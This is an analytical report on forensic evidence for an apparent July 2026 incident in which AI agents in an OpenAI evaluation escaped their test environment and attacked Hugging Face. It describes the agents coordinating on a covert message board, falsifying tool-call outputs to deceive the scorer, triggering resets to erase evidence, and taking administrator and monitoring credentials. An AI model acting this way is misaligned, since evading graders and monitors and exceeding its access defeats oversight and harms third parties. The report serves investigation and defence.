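An agent can produce different outputs from the same input. Models usually pick each piece of text partly at random, and the result also depends on the state of the tools and on which copy of the model handles the request. An investigator therefore can't regenerate a lost transcript by running the task again, and a rerun in which the agent behaves well doesn't disprove a transcript in which it behaved badly. Reruns are useful for estimating how often a model does something under given conditions, but this takes many runs and an accurate record of those conditions.

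### A custody record for the message board

The main message board from the July incident is a good test of these rules because it was a live, shared store that its users had reasons to tamper with. The record below draws on the account by Wijk and colleagues. "Documented" means the outside researchers saw supporting records or took part themselves. "Attested" means the entry relies on OpenAI's statement. "Open" means the published account leaves the matter unsettled.

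| Date (2026) | Event | Basis | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 July | OpenAI starts a fresh copy of Artifactory, erasing an earlier board | OpenAI's statement | Attested |
| 8 July | Agents start the main board | Messages and transcripts | Documented |
| 13 July | Agents obtain Artifactory administrator credentials | Messages and transcripts | Documented; use of the credentials open |
| 14–19 July | Agents keep using the board | Dated entries, but no transcripts from the last days | Use documented; alteration open |
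| By 19 July | Agents hold administrator rights on the cluster running Artifactory | OpenAI's conference talk | Attested |
| 20 July | OpenAI copies the cache | OpenAI's statement; the last entries date from 19 July | Attested |
| 20–31 July | OpenAI stores the copy and extracts the messages | No hash or transfer log mentioned | Open |
| 31 July | Researchers receive 1.2 million entries | Their own account | Documented |

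The first row shows a common mistake in incident response, destroying evidence while fixing the problem. Agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. When it wiped the system on 6 July, it was responding in part to agents having gained administrator access, so it already knew it had a security problem. Wiping the system was a reasonable way to remove whatever the agents had left there, but it also destroyed the evidence of how they had been communicating, and Wijk and colleagues mention no backup. The one earlier transcript they saw shows an agent discovering a bulletin board run by other agents. A copy of the old cache might have shown how many agents used the board and whether they had already begun planning together.

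The week before collection is the weakest part of the record. Wijk and colleagues thought alteration unlikely because the agents in their transcripts tried to edit or delete messages but never succeeded, and had little reason to delete them. But the agents acquired administrator credentials only at the end of the period the transcripts cover, so their earlier failures don't show what they could do with those credentials.

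The board was certainly in use during the week of 7–13 July. About 82,000 of the 1.2 million entries fall outside that week, almost certainly after it, because OpenAI had emptied the cache on 6 July. Nearly all of these are file fragments or entries that the researchers could not classify. Another set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July, and many signed their messages.

Those signatures are the only cryptographic protection that Wijk and colleagues describe in the data, and the agents added it themselves. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, some agents posted public keys and began signing messages with their private keys. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and the board held 429 signed messages. An administrator who edited a signed message would break its signature, but could still delete the message or replace both the message and the key. Signed messages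 make up less than 1% of the roughly 63,000 individual messages.

The researchers could also trace nearly every message they sampled to its writer, which makes large-scale forgery unlikely. Deleted messages would never appear in such a sample, so to find them an investigator has to list the successful posts in the transcripts and look for each one in the dump. Wijk and colleagues did build a second set of messages from the transcripts, for a different purpose. It contained about 110,000 messages, compared with about 70,000 messages and files in the dump. They attributed the excess mainly to posts that failed, for instance because they were too long, and partly to double counting. That is plausible, but a surplus that large could also include a modest number of deleted messages.

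A hash made on 20 July would have helped verify what happened to the files after that date, though not before it. OpenAI's copy held about 20 million files and directories, and the researchers worked directly with only the 1.2 million whose names began with "zz", the agents' usual prefix for messages. They examined the rest together with an OpenAI researcher and found no sign of deliberate communication. With a hash of the full copy and a saved extraction script, anyone could later repeat that selection and confirm that nothing else had been lost. A hash might also help explain why 1,366 of the 5,855 files identified on the board were incomplete or corrupted. Some agents stopped partway through sending a file, but copying errors are hard to rule out without a check against the source. OpenAI may well have kept hashes and transfer logs internally, and publishing them would take little effort.

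Chain of custody also covers investigators' own notes. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that set a tripwire to detect the scorer, triggered it by accident and expressed concern about the confusion it had caused on the board. They concede that they lost track of which agent this was and that the passage may come from a related project. They could not check this after leaving OpenAI's offices. They also reassembled one quoted message from two fragments while off-site, and say they no longer remember some of the searches they ran on their first visit.

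None of this threatens the main findings, and the researchers saw many similar passages about tripwires. But under ISO/IEC 27037, an independent assessor should be able to review what an investigator did, which isn't fully possible here. The remedy is simple. Whenever someone copies a passage, a script can save the transcript's identifier, the position of the passage and a hash of the text. A similar script can log every search with its instructions and results. These records matter more when AI agents do most of the reading, since they can run more searches in an hour than three people will remember.

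### Preserving the model

OpenAI's decision to deactivate and encrypt HPIM and restrict research access to it protects the weights from casual changes. But the weights are useful as evidence only if somebody can access them under agreed conditions, and Wijk and colleagues describe no procedure for that.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that whoever holds the weights hash and sign them, save checkpoints from training, and record where the model and its data came from. For HPIM, the hash should be taken before the model is encrypted, so that an investigator can confirm after decryption that it is the same model. The custody log should name everyone who holds a key.

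The weights alone would not be enough for a rerun. The agents also had instructions, budgets, test containers and a particular installation of Artifactory, and each was reacting to messages from hundreds of others, so nobody could replay the whole incident. An investigator could still take the text an agent had in front of it when it decided to join the attack, run HPIM on that text many times, and then repeat the runs with one element removed, such as the request from another agent. If the model joined much less often without that request, that would be evidence that the request mattered. The test requires the exact text from the transcript and the model's settings, so a preserved model would be of limited use without them.

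### Logs that reveal tampering

Hashing a log only at collection leaves it unprotected until then. A tamper-evident log protects entries soon after the events they record. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) presents such a design for Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different organisations find one another, hand over tasks and exchange results.

Their system saves selected events as records, such as a request and its response or the description an agent publishes of its abilities. It then works out relationships between them, for example that a particular request used a particular ability. Each record and each relationship gets its own hash:

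commitment = SHA-256(type label + zero byte + content)

The label prevents anyone from presenting a relationship as a record. The system then combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash is left. In this structure, called a Merkle tree, changing any record changes the final hash, or root. The root alone doesn't show how many items there were, because the tree duplicates the last item whenever a level has an odd number. A second hash therefore covers the whole file, including the number and order of the records.

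Finally, the system signs a receipt containing both hashes, the identity of the incident, the test settings, the signer and the time. An investigator can check everything offline with the signer's public key. If the signature or either hash fails, the software rejects the trace and draws no conclusions from it. If all three pass, it checks that the required records are present, then looks for six irregularities, such as an agent using an ability it never declared.

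Alshammari and colleagues tested the system in 240 runs, 20 with each irregularity and 20 with its harmless counterpart. The system found all 120 irregularities, raised no false alarms, and verified every receipt. Its median time was about 31 milliseconds for a trace with 1,000 hashed items. If the time kept growing in proportion to the number of items, 1.2 million would take less than a minute, but nobody has tried it at that scale.

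The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because one small model chose the actions, everything ran on a single laptop, and the model made the same choice every time in each set of 20 runs. The experiment is closer to 12 scenarios repeated 20 times than to 240 separate cases. More surprisingly, the evaluation didn't systematically test tampering with finished traces, although the system is meant to expose it. The claim that it would do so relies on SHA-256 and the signature method, which are strong, but also on the less certain assumption that the new software has no bugs.

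Systems of this kind also cannot prove that a record was true when someone wrote it, because they protect it only once it is signed. Alshammari and colleagues exclude events that the software never captured, a compromised capture program, and false records that are consistent with one another. In the July incident, some agents made their transcripts show commands that had not run, and a signature on such a transcript would still have verified.

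Tamper-evident logging could still have fixed the main weakness in the record of the message board. If OpenAI had computed a root for the Artifactory cache every hour and sent it to an outside party, an agent that deleted a message on 19 July could not have changed the roots from 9 July. A comparison would then have exposed the loss, provided OpenAI had also kept copies of the earlier entries. The signing key and the copies would have needed to be on a system the agents could not reach, since the agents gained administrator rights on the cluster. The logging would also have needed to cover the infrastructure, because the agents never used an official messaging protocol and a recorder attached only to A2A would have missed the board.

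### Legal duties to keep the evidence

The European Union's AI Act contains the most specific duties, though they apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under Article 73, a provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

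This last rule addresses the kind of problem that arose on 6 July. The company can still make repairs, but it must give notice first, and that is a natural time to ask whether a copy exists. But the rule probably would not have covered OpenAI's tests, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market.

The duties also start at different times. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but that the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the high-risk requirements, including the logging articles. Those requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law. A provider could therefore have to explain an incident more than a year before it has to keep the logs that would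 explain it. It is uncertain how far Article 73 reaches in the meantime, because it also concerns high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

The United States has no general equivalent for AI logs. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act against a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information once it should have expected a lawsuit. This rule helps preserve logs after a company has recognised an incident, but routine deletion before then is usually lawful.

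Even the EU's logging duties leave many decisions to the company. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, point out that the Act doesn't list tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation between agents among the things to log. They also warn that keeping logs for six months may not be enough if an attacker gradually plants instructions in an agent's memory. But agents' logs often contain personal data, which EU law doesn't allow companies to keep longer than they need.

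The Medicare portal case shows how much of a retention period can pass before an investigation begins. The portal, part of the US health insurance programme for older people, was accessed in June 2026. The access came to light in August, and the report followed in September. Logs kept for 30 days would have been deleted before anyone knew there was something to investigate. Logs kept for six months would have lasted until December, about three months after the report. Companies should set retention periods by how long incidents go unnoticed, and stop all routine deletion as soon as they suspect one.

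## Testing whether the logs are authentic and correctly timed

Careful custody can preserve a log that was false from the start because an agent influenced what went into it. Wijk and colleagues found such records from the Hugging Face incident. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied, some tool calls showed a command or result that differed from the real one.

### What the agents falsified

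Every case of falsification found was a small test. In one, an agent's command should have printed a certain word and then paused, but a different word came back immediately. The agent noted in its reasoning that the trick had worked. On 9 July, most agents could only add text to a genuine result, and at least 30 had managed some falsification by the end of the day. By the morning of 11 July, agents could display one command while running another. They shared the tools on the message board, hoping to deceive the scorer.

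A transcript with a falsified call still accurately shows the command the agent wrote and the result it received, but the command did not produce that result. The transcript is therefore poor evidence of what the agent's computer did. The chain of thought comes from the model, so tampering with the computer does not alter it.

The method had two weaknesses that help investigators. An agent had to prepare the method through actions that appeared in its transcript, and the agent couldn't see a hidden command's output unless the transcript showed it too. Investigators should therefore search for the preparations as well as the false results, and treat every later result in the same run as unconfirmed until another record supports it. Wijk and colleagues don't report how many runs contain only the preparations, so more than 96 transcripts may need this caution.

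### The missing intermediate cases

Wijk and colleagues concede that a sufficiently skilled falsification might leave no trace in a transcript. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because the crude tests they saw were far less severe than tampering that erases its own evidence. If agents had attempted such tampering, the researchers would expect to find some cases of intermediate severity, and they found none.

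This argument depends on agents improving in steps and on investigators recognising those steps. The history supports the first assumption, since the agents took about two days to go from adding text to replacing commands, and several seem to have crashed their own runs along the way. But they also shared finished tools, so an agent that downloaded one could go straight from a single test to serious use.

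The second assumption is weaker because the search missed some falsifications the researchers knew about, and an intermediate case would be harder to spot than a test with an obvious marker word. The researchers also didn't search the message board thoroughly for agents claiming a greater success. The argument is good evidence against widespread serious falsification up to 13 July, but it can't rule out a few skilled cases.

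OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they guess that a grader looking for cheating would have read the same kind of transcript. OpenAI may mean only attempts to edit log entries after they were written, which the outside researchers never saw succeed. Or its graders and monitors may read a separate log, which would be a strong check on the transcripts. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing one falsified call as it appears in both the transcript and the log its graders and monitors see.

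### Records the agent could not change

An investigator should start by finding out which records the agent could write to. In July, agents could edit or delete logs inside their containers, the isolated environments where they worked, and many did. This did not affect the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, because a separate mechanism recorded them. One agent correctly concluded that its local log was "Not source of truth". But the separate mechanism protected a result only after receiving it, and the agents had learned to interfere before then.

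How far a log can be trusted can also change during an incident. According to OpenAI's table of events, agents were inside its store of credentials at 14:43 UTC on 19 July and read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no tampering with the tool, which had raised an alert at 12:03. Still, an investigator would want outside evidence to support anything those sensors recorded after 14:43.

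### Comparing the accounts

The next check is to compare the log with records that another party holds. The best match in this case is the evidence that linked the two companies' investigations on 20 July. It included the credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, OpenAI's Artifactory hostname, and the outside storage account that the agents had used. These details are specific, and Hugging Face had found them before either company knew they were investigating the same attack.

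*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) also describes how the replaced credentials revealed the connection, but it adds no independent evidence because Willison built the timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

The table compares the times that OpenAI and the outside researchers give for five events, all in UTC.

| Event | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
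| --- | --- | --- |
| Main message board begins | 8 July, 16:01 | 8 July, about 23:00 |
| Agents run code in a rented sandbox | 9 July, 08:30 | Morning of 9 July |
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 10 July, about 09:40 |
| A malicious dataset exposes a server's secrets | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July, about 04:40 |
| Agents run commands on Hugging Face's machines | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 July, about 16:00 |

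The seven-hour difference in the first row is probably there because the two sources date different events. OpenAI gives the time a directory was first successfully created, while Wijk and colleagues give the time of the first message intended for other agents. They report that the message's author had discovered how to create directories seven hours earlier. Seven hours before 23:00 is 16:00, which is almost exactly OpenAI's time.

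The two accounts agree on when the agent found the credentials but not on how many it found. OpenAI counts 14 working credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. The agent may have posted two immediately and the rest later, but neither account explains the difference. The close agreement on times is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data behind both columns came largely from OpenAI.

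A more important conflict is over whether the message board that agents used before 6 July was erased. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI told them the switch to a fresh copy of Artifactory erased it. But OpenAI writes in its own report that it took the compromised system offline on 5 July and "preserved its storage". It also dates the old board's first post to 17:06 on 12 May and quotes a message from that day. So at least some of the evidence that the outside researchers believed was lost seems to survive, and a later investigator could ask for it.

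Hugging Face's timeline relies on logs that the agents left on the rented sandbox. OpenAI had no control over those logs, but the agents had full control of the sandbox and could have changed them. Hugging Face's server logs are a better check on what happened inside its own systems.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks the roughly 17,600 actions in that timeline down by day:

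| Date | Reconstructed actions |
| --- | --- |
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

Activity on the message board also peaked on 11 July, but this is only weak support. Message counts don't measure actions, and a peak that day would fit many different accounts of the attack. The count for 9 July also includes messages from the agents' escape from their test environment, so it doesn't measure only attacks on Hugging Face's servers.

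In other places, one account relies on another. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face states that OpenAI ran the evaluation on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face's servers could not have recorded that, so OpenAI is the likely source. OpenAI and the outside researchers also drew on each other's work. OpenAI doesn't say which key findings CrowdStrike helped validate, so readers can't assume that any particular event in the table was checked. An investigator should trace each claim to the log behind it and count logs rather than reports, because several reports may repeat a single record.

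### Looking for effects and gaps

An action that happened should usually have left effects outside the log. One of the agents ran a command that should have created a file, saw the expected output, and then found no file. The agent concluded that its falsification had worked, and an investigator could use the same check to detect falsified output. Elapsed time can also help, since a command that includes a long pause should not finish instantly.

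Larger actions leave traces with several parties. OpenAI reports that agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from Hugging Face twice on 12 July, first to the rented sandbox and then, at 17:28, through Artifactory. Hugging Face's storage logs should therefore show two transfers of about that size, and OpenAI's network logs should show one arriving. If Hugging Face's logs showed both transfers but OpenAI's showed none, the investigator would have reason to doubt OpenAI's network logs or the reported route.

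Outsiders can sometimes check the effects of agents' actions without either company's help. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, draws on more than 500 items that the agents left in public repositories. This collection can confirm that agents uploaded particular material. An item's absence is much weaker evidence that agents never uploaded it, because anyone with write access to the repository could have removed it.

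The last check is for gaps in the logs. A container reset removed recent activity from both the transcript and the agent's memory, and one agent later found messages it had written but did not remember sending. Agents also tried to trigger resets to remove evidence of cheating. Wijk and colleagues saw no attempt succeed, but they note that a successful one could have erased its own record. Investigators therefore can't tell from a gap alone whether an agent caused it.

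Agents found these gaps by setting up programs that posted regular updates to the message board, so that a break in the updates marked a reset. Operators can do the same by writing a numbered entry to an outside log every minute, even when nothing happens. An investigator can then see when recording stopped and look for what else happened around that time.

### Working out when each action happened

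The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available, so the researchers worked them out from places in the transcripts where the current time appeared. For example, an agent might have asked its computer for the date or received a web page stamped with the current time. The researchers' software checked that each of these timestamps came from a real tool result and fitted the order of the transcript.

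They estimated the times in between by linear interpolation, which spreads the elapsed time evenly over the messages in the transcript:

estimated time = first reading + (messages since first reading / messages between readings) × time between readings

If an agent saw a clock reading of 10:00 and then one of 10:20 ten messages later, the fifth message after the first reading gets an estimated time of 10:10. For messages before the first reading or after the last, the researchers extended the trend from nearby readings if at least four lay close to a straight line. Otherwise, they interpolated to the run's approximate start or end. They also adjusted for container resets, but OpenAI redacted the details.

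Researchers tested the method about 139,000 times, each time hiding one clock reading and estimating it from the readings around it.

| Measure | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Median | About 12 seconds |
| 90th percentile | About 1 minute |
| Share within 5 minutes | 99.8% |
| Fifth-largest error | About 20 minutes |
| Largest error | About 9 hours |

These figures are good, but they come mostly from the easy parts of the transcripts. The test can use a clock reading only if there is another reading on each side, and readings tend to come in clusters. If an agent checks the time 60 times in ten minutes and then works for five hours without checking again, nearly all the test cases come from those ten minutes, although estimates for the five hours could be far worse. Hiding whole clusters of readings would be a tougher test because it would imitate the long stretches without a clock.

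A second check partly addresses this problem. The researchers asked OpenAI for the correct times of 20 actions, ten at clock readings and ten between readings, where the times had been estimated. The readings were accurate to within seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes. But ten estimates are too few to rule out occasional large errors. Even if a quarter of the estimates were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. Wijk and colleagues warn that some timestamps may be off by hours where readings are sparse or near the start or end of a run.

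### When an error reverses two events

Timing errors of a few minutes can matter a great deal when an investigator wants to know who discovered something first, though they make little difference to a graph of hourly activity.

Suppose agent A sees a clock at 14:00 and again at 15:00, ten messages later, and finds a password in the third message. Agent B, which checks the time constantly, uses the same password at 14:30. Interpolation puts A's discovery at 14:18, early enough for B to have learned the password from A. But if A's first message started a search that took 40 minutes, the other nine messages shared the last 20, and A found the password at about 14:44. In that case, B must have got it elsewhere.

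The clock readings alone show only that A found the password between 14:00 and 15:00. That range includes 14:30, so the readings don't show whether A found it before or after then. An investigator should give such a range whenever a finding depends on the order of events, and look for other evidence if two ranges overlap.

Wijk and colleagues faced a similar problem with the falsified tool calls. At least three agents seem to have succeeded in falsifying tool calls before the agent whose announcement made the idea popular, but the researchers acknowledge that wrong timestamps could explain this. Their search also flagged an apparent falsification from before the message board existed. A genuine case that early would mean an agent had developed the idea without the board's help. They concluded that the estimated time was probably far off, that the transcript was out of order, or that the event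 was not a falsification.

The order of actions within a single transcript is usually more reliable than their times. In one run, the transcript ended roughly 22 seconds after a successful falsification, and the researchers inferred that the agent had probably crashed its own system. The 22-second figure deserves little weight because the timing method is least reliable near the end of a run. The transcript's ending soon after the falsification is better evidence.

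### How cyber forensics handles clocks

Forensic examiners rarely trust a computer's clock without checking it. RFC 3227, the evidence collection guidelines discussed earlier, advises them to record how far the system clock differs from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and note whether each timestamp uses UTC or local time. If a clock was three minutes fast on Monday and five minutes fast on Wednesday, an examiner might estimate that it was four minutes fast on Tuesday. This is also linear interpolation, but the assumption of steady change is safer here because clocks often drift at a fairly steady rate, whereas an agent may spend two seconds on one action and 40 minutes on the next.

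Examiners also compare several records of the same event. Windows, for example, usually stores two sets of times for each file. Common tools for backdating files change the set that users normally see but not the other, so a mismatch can expose the change.

Investigators can put some events in order without a clock. Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) sets out the principle that a message is sent before it is received. If agent B quotes a message from agent A, A must have written it first, whatever the estimated times. The message board is especially useful because its entries also carry creation times from the server, which investigators can use to check the reconstructed times in the transcripts. However, someone could have altered the creation times in the week before OpenAI copied the board.

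An agent that can falsify a command's output could also falsify the date in that output, which would shift every estimate based on it. There is no sign that agents did this in July, and the software's checks should have caught a large shift. To catch a small one, an investigator would need a record of times outside the agent's control, such as when OpenAI's servers received each request from the agent's run.

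## Measuring how much of the activity the evidence covers

Genuine, correctly timed transcripts can still mislead if they leave out most of the agents involved. Completeness is the share of the relevant activity that the available records capture, and an investigator needs to estimate it before calling a behaviour common, rare or absent. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's first selection of transcripts seems to have covered only about a quarter of the attack. The outside researchers found the gap by comparing the transcripts with the message board.

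### What a keyword search selects

OpenAI found the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for mentions of the rented sandbox, the flaws the agents exploited, Hugging Face's web address and the location of the message board, among other terms. This is a sensible way to find participants and piece together a timeline, but it can't show how common a behaviour was, because the search terms, as well as the agents' behaviour, affect which transcripts are found.

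Suppose 1,000 agents read the board, 600 join the attack and 400 ignore it. Searching the transcripts for the names of Hugging Face's servers will return almost only the 600 attackers, because the other 400 had no reason to mention those servers. An investigator who relies on those results might report that 98% of agents attacked, when the true share is 60%. Reading more transcripts found by the same search would make the 98% look more precise without correcting it.

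Long runs cause a subtler bias in keyword searches. An agent that works for three days has more chances to mention a keyword, and more chances to do something unusual, than one that stops after an hour. A keyword search can therefore overstate how common a behaviour is across runs, even when the behaviour is unrelated to the search terms.

OpenAI's simpler search for the last visit returned 1,074 transcripts from HPIM and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Percentages from this set are easier to interpret because they refer to a definite group, the agents that mentioned the board, but they don't describe every agent in the tests. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in about 7% of their transcripts, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 20,000 and no agent outside the set falsified a tool call, the rate for the whole experiment was about 0.5%.

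### Tracing messages back to their writers

Wijk and colleagues could use the message board to measure coverage because OpenAI had copied all of it, without searching for particular agents. They drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the writer of each one. If the transcripts contain a quarter of the board's activity, the search should find the writers of about 25 of the 100 messages. A match counts only if the transcript contains the command that posted the message, because the text also appears in the transcript of every agent that read it.

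The researchers left files out of the sample because agents had split each one into hundreds or thousands of pieces. These pieces made up about 87% of the entries beginning with "zz", the agents' message prefix, so a sample of all entries would mostly have tested who sent the largest files. The result therefore does not directly cover file sharing, which is how agents distributed their tools. A separate sample from the roughly 5,900 files would cover it.

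In the first test, 15 of the 100 messages were about the attack, and the researchers found the writers of three. OpenAI searched in more detail for the writers of the same 15 and found six. It also drew its own sample of 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to their writers. Elsewhere in their report, Wijk and colleagues give OpenAI's result as roughly 30%, probably to allow for matches that OpenAI missed.

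After getting the larger set of transcripts, the researchers drew 100 new messages and told the AI agent to try other methods whenever a search failed. It found the exact action behind 93 messages and, by the researchers' count, identified an agent for 99. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Clopper and Pearson's exact method (1934).

| Transcripts | Messages tested | Traced | 95% interval |
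| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 285, researchers' search | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) | 4% to 48% |
| About 285, OpenAI's closer search | The same 15 | 6 (40%) | 16% to 68% |
| About 285, OpenAI's larger sample | About 300 about the attack | About 75 (25%) | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300, exact action found | 100 on any subject | 93 (93%) | 86% to 97% |
| About 1,300, agent found | The same 100 | 99 (99%) | 94.6% to nearly 100% |

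An interval gives the range of true shares that fit the result reasonably well. For the first row, a sample of 15 would produce three or more matches only about 2.5% of the time if the transcripts contained 4% of the attack messages, and three or fewer about 2.5% of the time if they contained 48%.

Three matches in 15 barely support the researchers' warning that they held only a minority of the attack, because the upper end of the confidence interval is just below half. Six matches in 15 don't support it at the same confidence level. OpenAI's larger sample settled the question. The increase from three to six also shows that a failed search doesn't prove a transcript is missing, so a low tracing rate is best treated as a minimum.

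### Does "well over 95%" follow?

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. The best estimate from their sample is 99%, but the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is 94.6%. A one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at the lower end, gives 95.3%. The sample therefore supports "about 95% or more". "Well over 95%" is probably true, but a sample of 100 messages is too small to establish it. Tracing 990 of 1,000 messages would have raised the lower limit to about 98%.

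The rows of their results table also add up to 101:

| Result | Messages |
| --- | --- |
| Agent and exact action found | 93 |
| Likely agent found, but the message came after its transcript ended | 3 |
| Agent found, but a container reset had removed the action | 2 |
| Likely agent found, but the action was missing for no known reason | 1 |
| Agent found that had probably written a script that sent the message | 1 |
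| No agent found | 1 |

The researchers probably counted one message twice. According to a footnote, one of the three late messages came from a script running in the background, so it would also fit the row for scripts. The double count would barely matter, because if they tested 100 messages and failed to find an agent for one, they found an agent for the other 99, whichever row's count is too high.

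The uncertainty in the "likely" matches matters more. Four of the 99 matches left after removing the probable duplicate rest on clues such as an agent's name and the content of the message, and any agent could post under any name. Counting only the 95 secure matches gives an interval of 89% to 98%.

The final sample also covered every subject on the board, so it provides weaker evidence about the attack alone. If about 15 of the messages again concerned Hugging Face and the researchers traced them all, the lower limit for attack messages would be only 78%. An investigator whose main finding concerns one part of an incident should draw a separate sample from that part.

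### Missing agents and missing stretches

If an agent is missing entirely, an investigator undercounts the participants and may lose the only record of an important decision. If part of a transcript is missing, the investigator knows the agent took part but not everything it did. The difference between 99 and 93 roughly measures these missing parts. Wijk and colleagues use it to estimate that they held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. That is a fair central estimate, but the true figure could be as low as 86%.

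Some transcripts seem to end too early. The three late messages appeared about 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after their transcripts stopped. The last message is ambiguous, because the background script could have kept running after the agent had finished.

Container resets account for other gaps. The researchers estimated the length of some resets, assumed the rest were similar, and calculated that agents had lost 7.5% of their running time after finding the board. They thought this overstated the lost activity and settled on 3–4%, for reasons that OpenAI redacted. They call this consistent with the two reset messages in their sample, but two in 100 is consistent with rates from about 0.2% to 7%, and both messages came from the same agent.

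A random loss of 3–4% would hardly matter, but the resets came in waves, and the researchers saw weak signs that some followed agents' experiments with falsifying tool calls. The missing stretches could therefore have a higher rate of tampering than the surviving ones, so an investigator can't correct for the loss by adding 4% to the number of known cases.

The two reset messages also show why clustered messages are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. An agent's messages tend to be all present or all absent, because they depend on the same transcript. The intervals above are still valid for the share of messages, because the researchers drew each message independently from the whole board, but 100 messages don't provide 100 separate pieces of evidence about agents or resets.

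The problem is worse if an investigator picks a few agents and checks several messages from each. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample = messages / (1 + (messages per agent − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if messages from the same agent are no more alike than messages from different agents, and 1 if each agent's messages are always all present or all missing. With five messages from each of 20 agents and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 messages give about as much information as 33 independent ones. A tracing rate of 93% would then have an interval of roughly 80% to 99%.

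### What tracing cannot see

A random sample of messages mostly tests coverage of the agents that posted most. The board held about 63,000 messages from roughly 1,200 agents, or around 50 each. Suppose the transcripts of another 100 agents were missing, and each had posted only once. Their posts would make up less than 0.2% of the messages, and a random sample of 100 messages would miss all of them about 85% of the time. The evidence could therefore cover over 95% of the activity even if the share of agents missing were much larger than the share of activity missing. To check for missing agents, an investigator could list the names on the board and sample from that list, after allowing for agents that used several names.

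Tracing also can't find agents that never wrote to this board. Some used another part of the Artifactory cache, hid messages in labels attached to cached files, or requested web pages with invented names that other agents could read. Others exchanged files through outside services or datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on Artifactory, but this excludes everything sent outside Artifactory. The estimate matched the researchers' impression, though they didn't investigate it carefully.

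The board shows only what agents wrote about the attack, and an agent could also have attacked Hugging Face without posting anything. To better test coverage of such agents, an investigator could draw 100 commands at random from Hugging Face's server logs and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. The share found would estimate how much of the attack the transcripts cover.

### What finding nothing is worth

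Investigators often report that they looked for a behaviour and found no examples. If they read *n* random transcripts, would have recognised every case and found none, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Transcripts read | Cases found | True rate could still be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 1,300 | 0 | 0.23% |

For all but the smallest samples, dividing three by the number of transcripts gives nearly the same answer.

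On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for deception and attempts to avoid detection. A search that small can easily miss something important. They later found falsified tool calls at a rate of 7%. At that rate, 10 random transcripts would contain no case 48% of the time, and 30 would contain none 11% of the time. These percentages don't strictly apply to the first check, because the transcripts weren't all chosen at random. An OpenAI researcher had picked some of them as important.

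The 0.23% bound is useful for predicting how similar agents would behave in another test. Among 20,000 more agents, 0.23% would be 46. If the 1,300 transcripts covered every agent on the board and a perfect reader found no case, there was no case in that group. As a prediction, the bound may be too low, because these agents read one another's messages and so didn't behave independently. It rises further if the reader misses cases, and roughly doubles if the reader catches only half of them.

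### How lawyers test a document search

Lawyers face much the same problem in electronic disclosure, when each side in a lawsuit must find relevant documents among its own files. Blair and Maron (1985) tested keyword searches for this purpose in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. Legal staff searched about 40,000 documents for a large corporate case until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found about 20%, largely because people had described the same events in words the searchers didn't expect. AI agents make this harder by inventing their own terms. In July they called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript showed it had seen the flag by illegitimate means, so a search for "cheating" would miss many of those discussions.

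An elusion test measures what a search has missed. *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted Review* (2013) defines elusion as the share of documents judged irrelevant that are in fact relevant. Reviewers draw a random sample from the documents the search rejected, read them and count the relevant ones. They can then estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found:

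missed documents = elusion rate × rejected documents

recall = found documents / (found documents + missed documents)

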